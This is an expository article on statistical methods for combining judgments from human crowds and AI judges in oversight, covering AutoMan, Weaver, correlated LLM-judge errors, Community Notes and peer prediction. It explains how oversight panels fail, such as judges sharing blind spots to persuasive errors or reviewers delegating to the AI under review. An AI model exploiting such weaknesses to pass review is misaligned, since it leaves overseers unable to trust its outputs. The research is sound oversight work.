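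AutoMan is a programming system that makes these purchases automatically. Barowy, Curtsinger and colleagues, in *Automan*, let a programmer put a question to a crowd as if calling an ordinary function, with a budget and a confidence level, which is 95% unless the programmer changes it. AutoMan first posts just enough copies of the question to reach that level if everyone agrees. When *n* people choose at random among *k* options, they all agree with probability *k* × (1/*k*)^*n*, so the confidence in a unanimous answer is

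1 − *k* × (1/*k*)^*n*

To reach 95% confidence on a two-option question, AutoMan needs six workers who all agree. With four options it needs four workers, and for a seven-digit number it needs only two, since two people who guessed would almost never type the same digits. If the workers disagree, AutoMan posts more copies of the task and raises its threshold slightly to account for checking the votes more than once. If nobody accepts the task, it raises the pay and the time allowed. When the money runs out, the programmer can add more or accept a less certain answer.

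Barowy and colleagues tested AutoMan twice on each of 72 very hard photographs of licence plates. It read 91.6% correctly, at an average cost of about 12 cents. Two random readings of a plate would match less than once in a million tries, yet about 8% of the results were wrong, probably because several people misread a blurred character in the same way. AutoMan's confidence level is therefore the chance that the agreement is not an accident, which can be much higher than the chance that the answer is right. Barowy and colleagues state that they assume workers answer independently and, at worst, at random.

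### When people disagree for good reason

In one test of AutoMan, workers were asked how many spoiled apples were in a picture. Their answers split almost evenly between two numbers because they meant different things by "spoiled". AutoMan kept buying answers until one number was far enough ahead. Barowy and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour, since the system reached its confidence level. But the extra answers it paid for showed only which meaning was more popular.

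Jury theorems apply only to questions that have a correct answer independent of the vote, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. Many questions about an AI's output only partly meet this condition. Reviewers may agree on every fact in a medical answer and still disagree about whether it was too blunt. If 60% of people think it was, a majority vote among a thousand people will almost certainly judge it too blunt, and the result will look nearly certain even though 40% of people disagree.

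Methods that estimate accuracy can make this worse. Dawid and Skene's procedure will count the 40% as mistaken and give their answers less weight on other questions, including factual ones where they may be the better judges. Karger and colleagues mention that a requester can define the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say. This definition makes the mathematics work, and it is reasonable for a question such as whether a picture is suitable for children. It would defeat the purpose of oversight, because an AI's wrong answer would count as correct whenever it fooled most of the crowd.

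A requester can partly separate disagreement from error by asking the same people the same question again later. People who were guessing will often change their answers, while those with a settled view mostly will not. More votes or better reviewers help with guessing. When people have settled but different views, rewording the question or recording the split works better, as the "undecidable" label does for galaxies.

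### Weighting AI judges

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) applies these statistics to AI models that check other models. It starts from the observation that a language model asked the same question 100 times will usually give the right answer at least once, but has trouble telling which answer that was. The paper's system, Weaver, picks an answer by combining the verdicts of 33 verifiers, some of which are reward models and others LLM judges (language models that grade another model's output).

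Weaver first turns every verifier's score into a yes or no verdict and discards verifiers that give the same verdict too often to be useful. It then estimates each remaining verifier's accuracy from how often pairs of verifiers agree, using equations like those for reviewers A, B and C. Finally, it calculates the probability that each of the 100 answers is correct and returns the most probable one.

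In *Weaver*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen report that individual verifiers were right between 43% and 62% of the time on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. When 20 or more verifiers agreed, their joint verdict was right 91% of the time, and when they split evenly it was right 48% of the time.

The main experiment used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to write the answers. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method chose a correct answer.

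| How the answer is chosen | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first one | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| The most common of 100 | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| A perfect judge | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

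Weaver closed most of the gap between taking the first answer and choosing perfectly. It also slightly outscored o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, which averaged 86.7% with one answer per question. Ten well-regarded reward models, weighted equally, did barely better than using no verifier.

Some of Weaver's gain came from using more verifiers than the unweighted average in the table and dropping the bad ones. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave both methods the same verifiers, weighting still added between 2.4 and 10.1 points. The improvement tailed off as they added more verifiers, because the later ones tended to make the same mistakes on hard questions.

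Weaver needs known answers for only about 1% of the data, which might be five to ten examples, to estimate how often the model is right and where to set the cut-off between yes and no. Learning the weights directly from so few known answers gave accuracy about 20% lower on average than learning them from a full answer key. The researchers also explored fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, but they sorted the questions by how many of the model's answers were correct, which an overseer could not do without an answer key.

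Running more than 30 verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of computing, so the team trained one small model to predict Weaver's combined score. This model kept over 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computing needed for verification by 99.97%.

Weaver is good evidence that the old crowd statistics work on AI judges, but its task was easier than oversight because every question had a definite answer and Weaver only had to find the best of 100 candidates, much as Crowdproof's voters picked the best of several edits. It had trouble on a set of competition mathematics problems where few of the candidates were right. The verifiers also had up to 72 billion parameters, while the model they judged had 70 billion, so the judges were mostly checking an equal.

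All of these methods multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the judges' errors are independent given the true answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why independence is hard to combine with the jury theorem's other condition, that voters are right more often than not. Independence becomes plausible only after holding fixed everything the voters share, such as a piece of evidence they have all seen. But when that evidence is misleading, most of them will probably be wrong.

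## Errors that overseers share

In the running example, five reviewers who each notice 70% of errors catch about 42 of the 50 by majority vote, and a large enough crowd would catch them all. That calculation assumes every error is equally easy to notice. Suppose instead that 10 of the 50 are convincing, so that a reviewer notices each of them only 10% of the time, and each of the other 40 errors 85% of the time. One reviewer still catches 70% of the errors on average, or 35. But five reviewers now catch about 39 by majority vote, and a thousand catch 40, missing all ten convincing errors.

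These reviewers have not talked to one another, but their errors on wrong answers are still correlated. If one reviewer misses a wrong answer, that answer is probably one of the convincing ones, so the chance that a second reviewer also misses it rises from 30% to 60%.

Lowering the number of flags needed to reject an answer does not solve the problem. Reviewers flag convincing errors and right answers at the same 10% rate, so the developer cannot use the votes to tell them apart. If one flag from five reviewers were enough, the developer would reject about 4 of the 10 convincing errors and about 389 of the 950 right answers.

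### Effective votes

A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much information a crowd loses when its members err together. If *n* reviewers' errors have an average correlation of *r*, their average vote is as noisy as that of a smaller number of independent reviewers:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

When *r* is 0, every vote counts in full, and when *r* is 1, the whole crowd is worth one vote. Between those values, the crowd is worth at most 1/*r* votes, however many people join. In the example, *r* is 0.43 on the wrong answers, so five reviewers are worth 1.8 votes and a thousand are worth 2.3.

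A low effective number of votes is a reason for caution about a crowd, but it can't be converted directly into accuracy. The thousand reviewers count as only 2.3 independent votes, yet they still catch all 40 ordinary errors. The formula also doesn't show which errors the reviewers share.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise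 that number above about 2.6.

Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of language puzzles (SNLI and AlphaNLI) and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers. The last column shows the estimated accuracy of a majority vote if the same judges had made independent errors.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
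| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Unanimous verdicts were much less reliable than they would have been if the judges had erred independently. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Choosing judges from different companies did not help much, since the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different developers.

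The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair to the panel, because a developer needs an answer key to know which judge is best. On MNLI the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel was more accurate than a judge picked at random would be on average.

Some of these shared "errors" may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most annotators read differently. But ambiguity cannot explain the whole result. Kohli found that the panel was still worth just 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and the correct answers in RewardBench do not depend on a human vote.

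*SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of models to check product labels for online shops, reports a similar figure. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel still beat each of its members, so a panel worth two or three votes can be useful.

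### Why a different model may not be a second opinion

Earlier studies had found the same pattern in far more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

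Models can be expected to share more errors than they would by choosing at random, because exam writers include deliberately tempting wrong options that people would often pick too. More worryingly, accurate models shared more of their errors than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing weak judges with strong ones therefore makes individual verdicts more accurate but less independent.

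Shared errors also distort judges' scores. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, and marks a correct answer as wrong when it would get the question wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, which are the models that scalable oversight mostly involves.

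*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. The researchers gave 39 models multiple-choice questions and measured how much more often each model agreed with each of nine judges than their accuracy alone would predict. The models then answered the same questions in their own words, and the judges marked those answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

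In one case, a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the larger one 51%. Barring a model from judging its own answers, the usual precaution against self-preference, does not remove this bias when the replacement judge tends to make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as their capabilities grew. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, so today's models could differ, but Kohli's tests of newer models give little reason to expect much more independent errors.

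### Methods that allow for shared errors

When several judges share a blind spot, a method that assumes independence, such as Dawid and Skene's, counts their agreement as several pieces of evidence. It also rates these judges as accurate because they agree so often, and so gives them more weight.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that adding judges may never fix errors that judges share. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of an AI's answers are wrong, and judges flag a right answer as wrong 30% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 80% are obvious, and 95% of judges flag them. The other 20% are so persuasive that only 5% of judges flag them. A typical judge then flags 77% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, which is much better than chance.

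A method that assumes judges err independently uses only the average flag rates, which are 30% for right answers and 77% for wrong ones. When 5% of a thousand judges flag an answer, the method rates it as almost certainly right, because 5% is much closer to 30% than to 77%. It therefore approves all the persuasive errors, which make up a tenth of all answers, however many judges there are. A method that accounts for how the judges vote together can reject these errors, because about 30% of a large crowd would flag a right answer. Its error rate falls towards zero as the number of judges grows.

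The second method requires knowing in advance how judges vote together on right answers and on wrong ones. The theorem assumes that these patterns are known exactly, but in practice software has to estimate them from the votes, and Balasubramanian and colleagues have not yet proved that the estimates lead to the correct rule. The two patterns must also differ. In the running example, reviewers flag convincing errors exactly as often as right answers, so no method could separate them by the votes alone.

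In practical tests, six language models judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was correct. The new method learned the dependence between each of the 15 pairs of judges from at most 1,000 to 3,000 items, without seeing the correct answers. It was right 90%, 79% and 68% of the time on the three tasks, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for a weighted vote that assumed the judges were independent.

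Kohli is more pessimistic and argues that a better voting rule can do little because the fault lies in the judges. In Kohli's tests, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. A rule that used the correlations closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another. But these rules only reweight the votes, while the method of Balasubramanian and colleagues can also treat a particular combination of votes as evidence. Its gains suggest that aggregation has more room to improve than Kohli's tests found. Still, the method was right on only 68% of the summaries, about half of which were correct, so it leaves many errors.

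More known answers would help a developer estimate these patterns, and the developer cannot easily do without them. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that statistical corrections can at most halve the number of known answers required when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

### Whether people are more diverse

People seem likely to make independent errors because they have different educations and experiences, and some evidence supports this. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three sets of language puzzles, about twice as many as the nine models were. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that people's answers to creative tasks vary much more than different models' answers do.

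The estimate of 4.0 to 5.8 is probably too favorable to the human crowd. The same annotators set the correct answers by majority vote, so a mistake that most of them made would have been scored as correct, and models that avoided it would have been marked wrong. A fair comparison requires questions whose answers come from another source. People can also lose their independence by consulting the same AI, as many Mechanical Turk workers apparently did by 2023.

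How much a crowd's errors differ also depends on what it is judging. When people label a photograph of a tree, most errors are individual ones, caused by tiredness or a wrong click. But ten people judging an AI's argument all read the same argument, so a persuasive mistake in it can mislead all of them.

This gets worse as the AI improves, if it gets rid of its obvious errors first. Suppose the next version makes only 4 of the 40 ordinary errors but still makes all 10 convincing ones. The same five reviewers, voting by majority and just as skilled as before, would catch about 4 of the 14 errors, or 28%, compared with 78% for the earlier version. Training the AI on the reviewers' verdicts can also shift its errors toward the convincing kind.

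Overseers can share fewer errors if they check different aspects of the work. For a computer program, one could read the code, another could run it on difficult inputs and a third could check the claims in its documentation. An explanation that misleads the overseer reading the code may have no effect on the one running it. Dividing the checks this way makes their errors more independent, whereas adding more people to read the code does not.

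### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes, the fact-checking program on X, addresses shared errors by looking at who agrees with whom. Contributors write notes that correct or add context to posts, and rate one another's notes as helpful or unhelpful. Software selects which notes to display to everyone. X, then called Twitter, began the program in January 2021 as Birdwatch. At first, a note needed 84% helpful ratings, which a group of like-minded raters could provide on their own.

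Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the rule that replaced it. The software tries to predict every rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as a sum of four parts:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software works only from the ratings. It chooses the viewpoints, slants and other values that best reproduce them, so people who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints. If a note's slant matches a rater's viewpoint, the last part is positive and explains some of that rater's approval. The note's score is the approval that viewpoint and leniency don't explain. X displays a note if its score is at least 0.40. A note that scores −0.08 or less counts as unhelpful, and one in between needs more ratings.

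Suppose the overall average is 0.2, and all raters are equally lenient but fall into two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. One note has 90 raters from the first camp, 95% of whom find it helpful, and 10 from the second, 5% of whom do. It would have passed the old rule because 86% of its ratings are helpful. The model gives it a slant of 0.45 and a score of 0.3, which is too low for display. A second note, which 70% of each camp finds helpful, would have failed the old rule. The model gives it a slant of 0 and a score of 0.5, which is high enough for X to display it.

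If only the first camp has rated a note, the camp's approval could come from either the note's quality or its slant. The model assigns most of it to slant, because it penalises large values, and does so five times as heavily for scores as for slants. If 95% of the first camp approve, which is 0.75 above the average, the model assigns 0.625 of this to slant and only 0.125 to the score. The note stays hidden until people in the other camp approve of it too.

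After a first round of scoring, the 2022 version also dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time or who had written too many unhelpful notes, and then scored everything again. These filters removed about half of the raters. They keep out careless people, but they would also remove a rater who often notices problems that everyone else misses.

### Results and gaps

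Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users who had not joined the program. People who saw a note chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with the post's misleading claim than those who saw the post alone, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. The model's notes also seemed more helpful to supporters of both main US parties, and the improvement was greater among Republicans. The researchers used this survey to choose their algorithm, so the 26% reduction they found in a later survey is probably more reliable. In a separate experiment on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the posts.

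The notes that X displays also appear to be accurate. Matthew Allen and colleagues checked notes about COVID-19 vaccines in 2024 and judged 97% of them entirely accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers who run the program, reports this result.

In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) examined 437,396 notes written up to mid-2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those later disappeared. Once a note became visible, it attracted many more ratings. Raters whose views resembled the writer's gave it more support, while those with opposing views increasingly rated it unhelpful. Notes on health and politics were among the most likely to disappear.

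The gaps are largest where the raters are most divided. In June 2026, a false claim spread on X that a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles had received none of the 24,000 votes in one batch. Contributors wrote fifty notes to correct it, but X displayed none of them, according to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. In October, the monitoring company NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the posts it identified as making false claims about the US midterm elections carried no note, as The Straits Times reported in *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

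A developer could use the same scoring rule for AI oversight by accepting an answer only if reviewers who usually disagree with each other approve of it. This would filter out answers that appeal only to one group's assumptions. It would also reject many good answers on divisive subjects, which may be acceptable if the developer can ask the AI for another. But the rule can only correct for divisions that show up in past ratings. If reviewers of every viewpoint accept a false proof, it gets a high score and no slant, as a correct proof would.

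### AI note writers

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting AI models write notes alongside people, while only people would rate the notes. The ratings would also help train the models. X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Miller and colleagues report that by September 2026, AI writers had helped increase the number of notes rated helpful each day by 86%.

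The largest writer, Community Writer, is a hybrid pipeline built around predictions of what raters will approve. It first estimates which posts are likely to receive a helpful note. Two versions of the Grok language model, one of them further trained on what raters found helpful in the past, then research each post and draft notes. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. After submission, the system checks the ratings every minute and deletes poorly rated notes, sometimes after only three ratings. It receives the ratings grouped by the raters' viewpoint, so it can tell whether one camp objects.

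In four weeks of June 2026, Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 were rated helpful. These made up 52% of all notes rated helpful on X but used only 22% of the ratings. This saves a lot of raters' time, which is scarce. DiResta and two colleagues (2026) report in *Briefing* that about 88% of all notes are still waiting for enough ratings. They also report that X runs the six accounts that use Community Writer, so a program meant to take fact-checking out of the company's hands now gets most of its published notes from the company.

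Writing corrections faster has not resolved disagreements among raters. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) built an independent AI writer to correct election rumours and found that an accurate, neutrally worded correction might still not appear. Both people and AI models had written notes on the Los Angeles rumours, but none received enough agreement from raters.

It is also unclear whether the notes are as accurate as they were before AI writers joined. The 97% accuracy figure dates from before then, and Miller and colleagues judge Community Writer by how often raters approve of its notes. The system discards 98% of its drafts, first by predicting approval and then by measuring it, so it keeps the notes that raters like best. Most of these may well be accurate, since raters value good sources. But if a mistaken note sounds right to people in both camps, every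 stage of the pipeline will select for it. Fact-checkers could measure how often this happens by checking a random sample of the notes that X displays.

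## Careless workers and how they are caught

A vote among reviewers is unreliable if half of them never read the answer. When a platform pays by the piece, a random click earns as much as a careful judgement and takes a fraction of the time. Workers who do this usually aren't trying to mislead anyone, and many would do the job properly if skipping it did not pay. Requesters can try to keep these workers out, or design the checks and the pay so that carelessness costs them money.

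### Reputation and qualification tests

The cheapest way to screen workers is to check their records. Mechanical Turk let requesters set a minimum approval rate and a minimum number of approved tasks. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, tested both. In one task, 216 workers marked every mention of two people or things in a short document. Fewer than a quarter of those with approval rates below 99% scored at least 80 out of 100. Even a 98% approval rate was a bad sign, probably because requesters rejected so little work.

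The number of approved tasks was a less reliable guide to quality. Among workers with approval rates of 99% or more, those with more approved tasks did better at marking mentions. But they were more likely to abandon the task after opening it, so those who finished were partly self-selected. When 224 workers rated how positive or negative short texts were, quality did not rise steadily with experience.

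These thresholds place a heavy burden on workers and almost none on requesters. Requesters commonly asked for 5,000 approved tasks, which took a median of 2.25 months according to workers' posts on Reddit. Kummerfeld estimates this at almost 200 hours of mostly poorly paid work. In *Mechanical Turk*, a 2021 blog post about running experiments online, Gureckis warns that people may also earn trusted accounts and then sell them.

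A qualification test measures skill more directly, since workers must answer sample questions before they can join. But workers know they are being tested. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) discusses online courses in which students must grade sample assignments accurately before they may grade each other's work. A student could grade the samples carefully and then make no effort on the real homework.

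Questions about the workers themselves are even easier to get around. In one experiment that Wortman Vaughan describes, 4.3% of workers said they had a child with autism when nothing depended on the answer. When the question screened workers for a later paid study, 7.8% said so. If the first figure is accurate, about 45% of those who passed the screen were impostors, although only 3.5% of all the workers had lied.

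### Test questions and attention checks

Requesters can catch careless workers with test questions, which are items with known answers hidden among the real ones. They drop workers who get too many wrong. reCAPTCHA used a similar check. It showed each visitor two scanned words, one with a known answer, and counted the visitor's reading of the other only if they got the known one right.

A worker who guesses on yes-or-no items has a 1 in 32 chance (0.5^5) of answering all five test questions correctly. But a careful worker who is right 90% of the time gets all five right only 59% of the time, so a requester who demands a perfect score will turn away about two in five careful workers. Asking 20 test questions and accepting 15 or more correct answers is much fairer, since about 99% of the careful workers then pass, and 2% of the guessers. However, the requester then pays each worker for 20 answers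 it already has.

The test questions also need the right mix of correct and wrong answers. On a random sample from the running example, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it would outscore one who reads. If 10 of the 20 test answers are wrong, the careless reviewer scores 10, while the one who reads scores 16 on average.

An attention check is an easier kind of test question that anyone paying attention should get right. Gureckis gave 300 people complicated instructions about a lottery and made them start again until they answered every question about the instructions correctly. About 16% needed more than three attempts, and one person needed 22. In another study, nearly 40% of participants failed simple questions about how physical objects behave. The researchers excluded those participants from the analysis but still paid them.

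Harder checks catch more careless people, but they also tire the honest ones, whose other answers may then get worse. Kummerfeld adds that if requesters don't pay people who fail a screening question, those people have worked for free. A better option is for requesters to open a short paid task to almost everyone and invite back the people who do it well.

### Paying for accuracy

Higher pay gets workers to do more tasks but does not reliably improve the quality of their work. Wortman Vaughan reviews several experiments in which better-paid workers did more tasks at the same quality. Bonuses for accuracy have had mixed results. They tend to work when spending longer on a task improves the answer and the bonus is large enough to notice. A five-cent bonus on top of a 50-cent payment did not help.

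It can be hard to guess which tasks benefit from extra effort. In a handwriting task, workers could read most words immediately, and looking longer at the rest did not help. A requester can test this by paying a fixed rate and checking whether workers who take longer do better. In oversight, a bonus may persuade reviewers to look harder for ordinary errors, but it will not help them find errors they could not recognise however long they looked.

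Even a small chance of being caught may make people more honest. In another experiment from the same survey, 175 workers rolled a die in private and earned 25 cents for each point they reported. The average report was 3.91, compared with about 3.5 expected from honest reports. In a second version, 232 workers reported 30 rolls each, so a long run of sixes would look suspicious. The average fell to 3.57, and only one worker claimed 30 sixes. The researchers ran the two versions at different times, so the workers may also have differed.

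### Truth serum and surprisingly popular answers

Accuracy bonuses require an answer key, which peer prediction replaces with other workers' answers. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the first peer prediction rule in 2005. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that their rule pays a worker according to how well their answer predicts the answer of another worker picked at random. To calculate the payment, the requester has to know in advance how workers' answers are related. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) credits Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum of 2004 as the first rule that does not need this knowledge.

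The truth serum asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how other people will answer. It pays for accurate predictions, and for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose a requester asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. 60% of people say yes, and they expect 80% of the crowd to agree with them. The other 40% know that the capital is Canberra, but they also know that this is a common mistake, so they expect 70% of the crowd to say yes. The average prediction is therefore 76% yes and 24% no. "No" got 40%, so it is more popular than people expected. Using simple averages, the payment for each answer is

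ln(actual share / predicted share)

which is ln(0.40/0.24) = 0.51 for "no" and ln(0.60/0.76) = −0.24 for "yes".

The "surprisingly popular" rule uses the same comparison to choose an answer. It picks the one that more people gave than the crowd predicted, which here is the correct answer, although a majority vote would get it wrong. This could be valuable for oversight, because a few reviewers may see an error and also know that most people would miss it. The rule does not help if no reviewer sees the error, or if no more reviewers see it than the crowd predicted.

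The truth serum also has practical problems. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that its guarantee requires very many people to answer each question, which is too expensive for most crowd work. A later version works with small groups, but it pays the most when everyone gives the same answer without looking at the task. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, add that people are notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities and that asking them for predictions is awkward.

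### Comparing answers across tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way to do without the predictions when each worker judges several items. Suppose Ann and Ben both judge photograph 1, Ann also judges photograph 2, and Ben also judges photograph 3. Ann earns a point if her answer on photograph 1 matches Ben's. She loses a point if her answer on photograph 2 matches Ben's answer on photograph 3. Because these are different photographs, matches between them show only how often the two would agree without looking. Neither worker knows which photographs the requester will use for the reward and which for the penalty.

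In the table, half the photographs contain a tree, and a worker who looks at the photograph is right 90% of the time. Half the photographs are also taller than they are wide, which is unrelated to whether they contain a tree. The figures are averages per photograph.

| What the two workers do | Points for agreeing | Points lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both look and answer honestly | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
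| One looks, the other always says yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always say yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both guess at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both say yes if the photograph is tall | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If workers were paid only for agreement, they would earn the most by always saying yes. Subtracting the second match removes that incentive, so workers earn more from honest work than from guessing or giving a fixed answer.

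The payment shrinks when one answer is much more common than the other. For two reviewers in the running example, who flag 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the average is

2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (0.7 − 0.1)^2 = 0.034

or about a ninth of what the honest workers in the table earn. The developer can make each point worth more money, but as the AI makes fewer errors, the difference in pay between reading and not reading gets smaller and harder to detect.

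Questions with more than two possible answers need a different rule. If one student thinks an essay deserves 1 out of 5, another is more likely than usual to give it a 2. Two graders could then earn more by both writing 1 whenever they thought the grade was 1 or 2. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades from online courses and found that this problem affected about two-thirds of the questions with three possible grades and all of those with more. Their solution, called Correlated Agreement, also gives a point for two different answers if that pair occurs more often than it would by chance. A 1 and a 2 can then count as agreement, so the graders gain nothing by writing 1 for both grades.

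### When everyone copies the same irrelevant signal

The last row of the table shows a more serious weakness. Workers who judge every photograph by its shape earn more than honest workers, without having to look for a tree. Once everyone does this, nobody can gain by changing alone, because an honest answer would match the others' only half the time, for a total of zero. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. Honest work is an equilibrium too, and the payment rule cannot control which one the workers end up in.

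Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this problem is unavoidable for general rules that use only the workers' reports. Without knowing in advance what honest answers look like, a requester cannot tell agreement about trees from agreement about shape. Students could all grade essays by length or the number of grammatical mistakes, and reviewers could judge AI answers by length, neat formatting or a confident tone. Workers do not always find such a shortcut. In some experiments with peer prediction, people answered honestly, while in another they settled on uninformative answers.

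The remedy that Gao and colleagues recommend is to have someone trustworthy check a few items. The requester pays a fixed amount for most answers, but on a random share of them pays a bonus if the worker agrees with the trusted judge. Careful work is then worthwhile if

share checked × bonus × gain in accuracy from working carefully > cost of the effort

If careful work takes effort worth 2 cents, the bonus is 50 cents, and care raises a worker's agreement with the judge from 50% to 90%, the requester needs to check just over 10% of the answers to make care worthwhile. With these checks, a worker's best choice no longer depends on what the others do.

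Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction to spot checks increases the number of checks by trusted judges needed to make honest work the best-paid equilibrium. This holds for all the applicable peer-prediction rules they knew of. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checking as very wasteful. Their own rule works without it, but only if workers cannot find a shared signal, such as the shape of a photograph.

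Another design, for grading large classes, arranges students in a tree. Trusted staff check only the students at the top, and peer prediction sets the rewards for every layer below. This resembles the hope in scalable oversight that a little trustworthy judgement can support a lot of other checking, but the design still requires staff who can recognise a good essay.

### Workers who hand the job to an AI

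By 2023, workers could take a shortcut by having ChatGPT write for them. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 for each summary they wrote of a medical abstract. The researchers trained software to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human ones. It classified 15 to 21 of the 46 summaries (33% to 46%) as machine-written, depending on the confidence threshold. The researchers also recorded keystrokes, and the software classified all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything as human, which suggests that it rarely mislabeled human writing.

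With so few summaries, the true share could have been anywhere from about 20% to 61%. The task was also unusually easy to hand to a chatbot, so the figure is not a sound estimate for all crowd work. But even the lower estimate, 33%, would be a serious problem for a panel. If each of five reviewers has that chance of passing the job to the same AI, the AI casts at least three votes on 20% of panels. At 46%, it does so on 43% of them. If the panel is reviewing that same AI, the AI is approving its own work.

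Attention checks are poorly suited to catching workers who use a language model, because they catch people who do not read and the model reads everything. In 2021, Gureckis was already worried about workers who would pass the checks themselves and leave the rest to a script. One suggested defence was to draw the questions at random from a large pool, so that a script written for one survey would soon fail. But a worker with a general-purpose AI does not need a new script for each survey. Test questions do not help much either, since the AI may answer them better than the worker would. Even if the answers are more accurate, the requester loses the independent human opinion.

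*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction to measure that loss. The requester first has a language model answer the same questions, then groups the questions by the model's answer. Within each group, workers earn points when their answers to the same question match and lose points when their answers to different questions match. In the group where the model's answer was yes, a worker who copied it will nearly always answer yes, so the gains and losses cancel out. Workers score well only if they agree more than the model's answers would explain. This is useful for oversight, where people are paid to add information that the AI's answers don't already contain.

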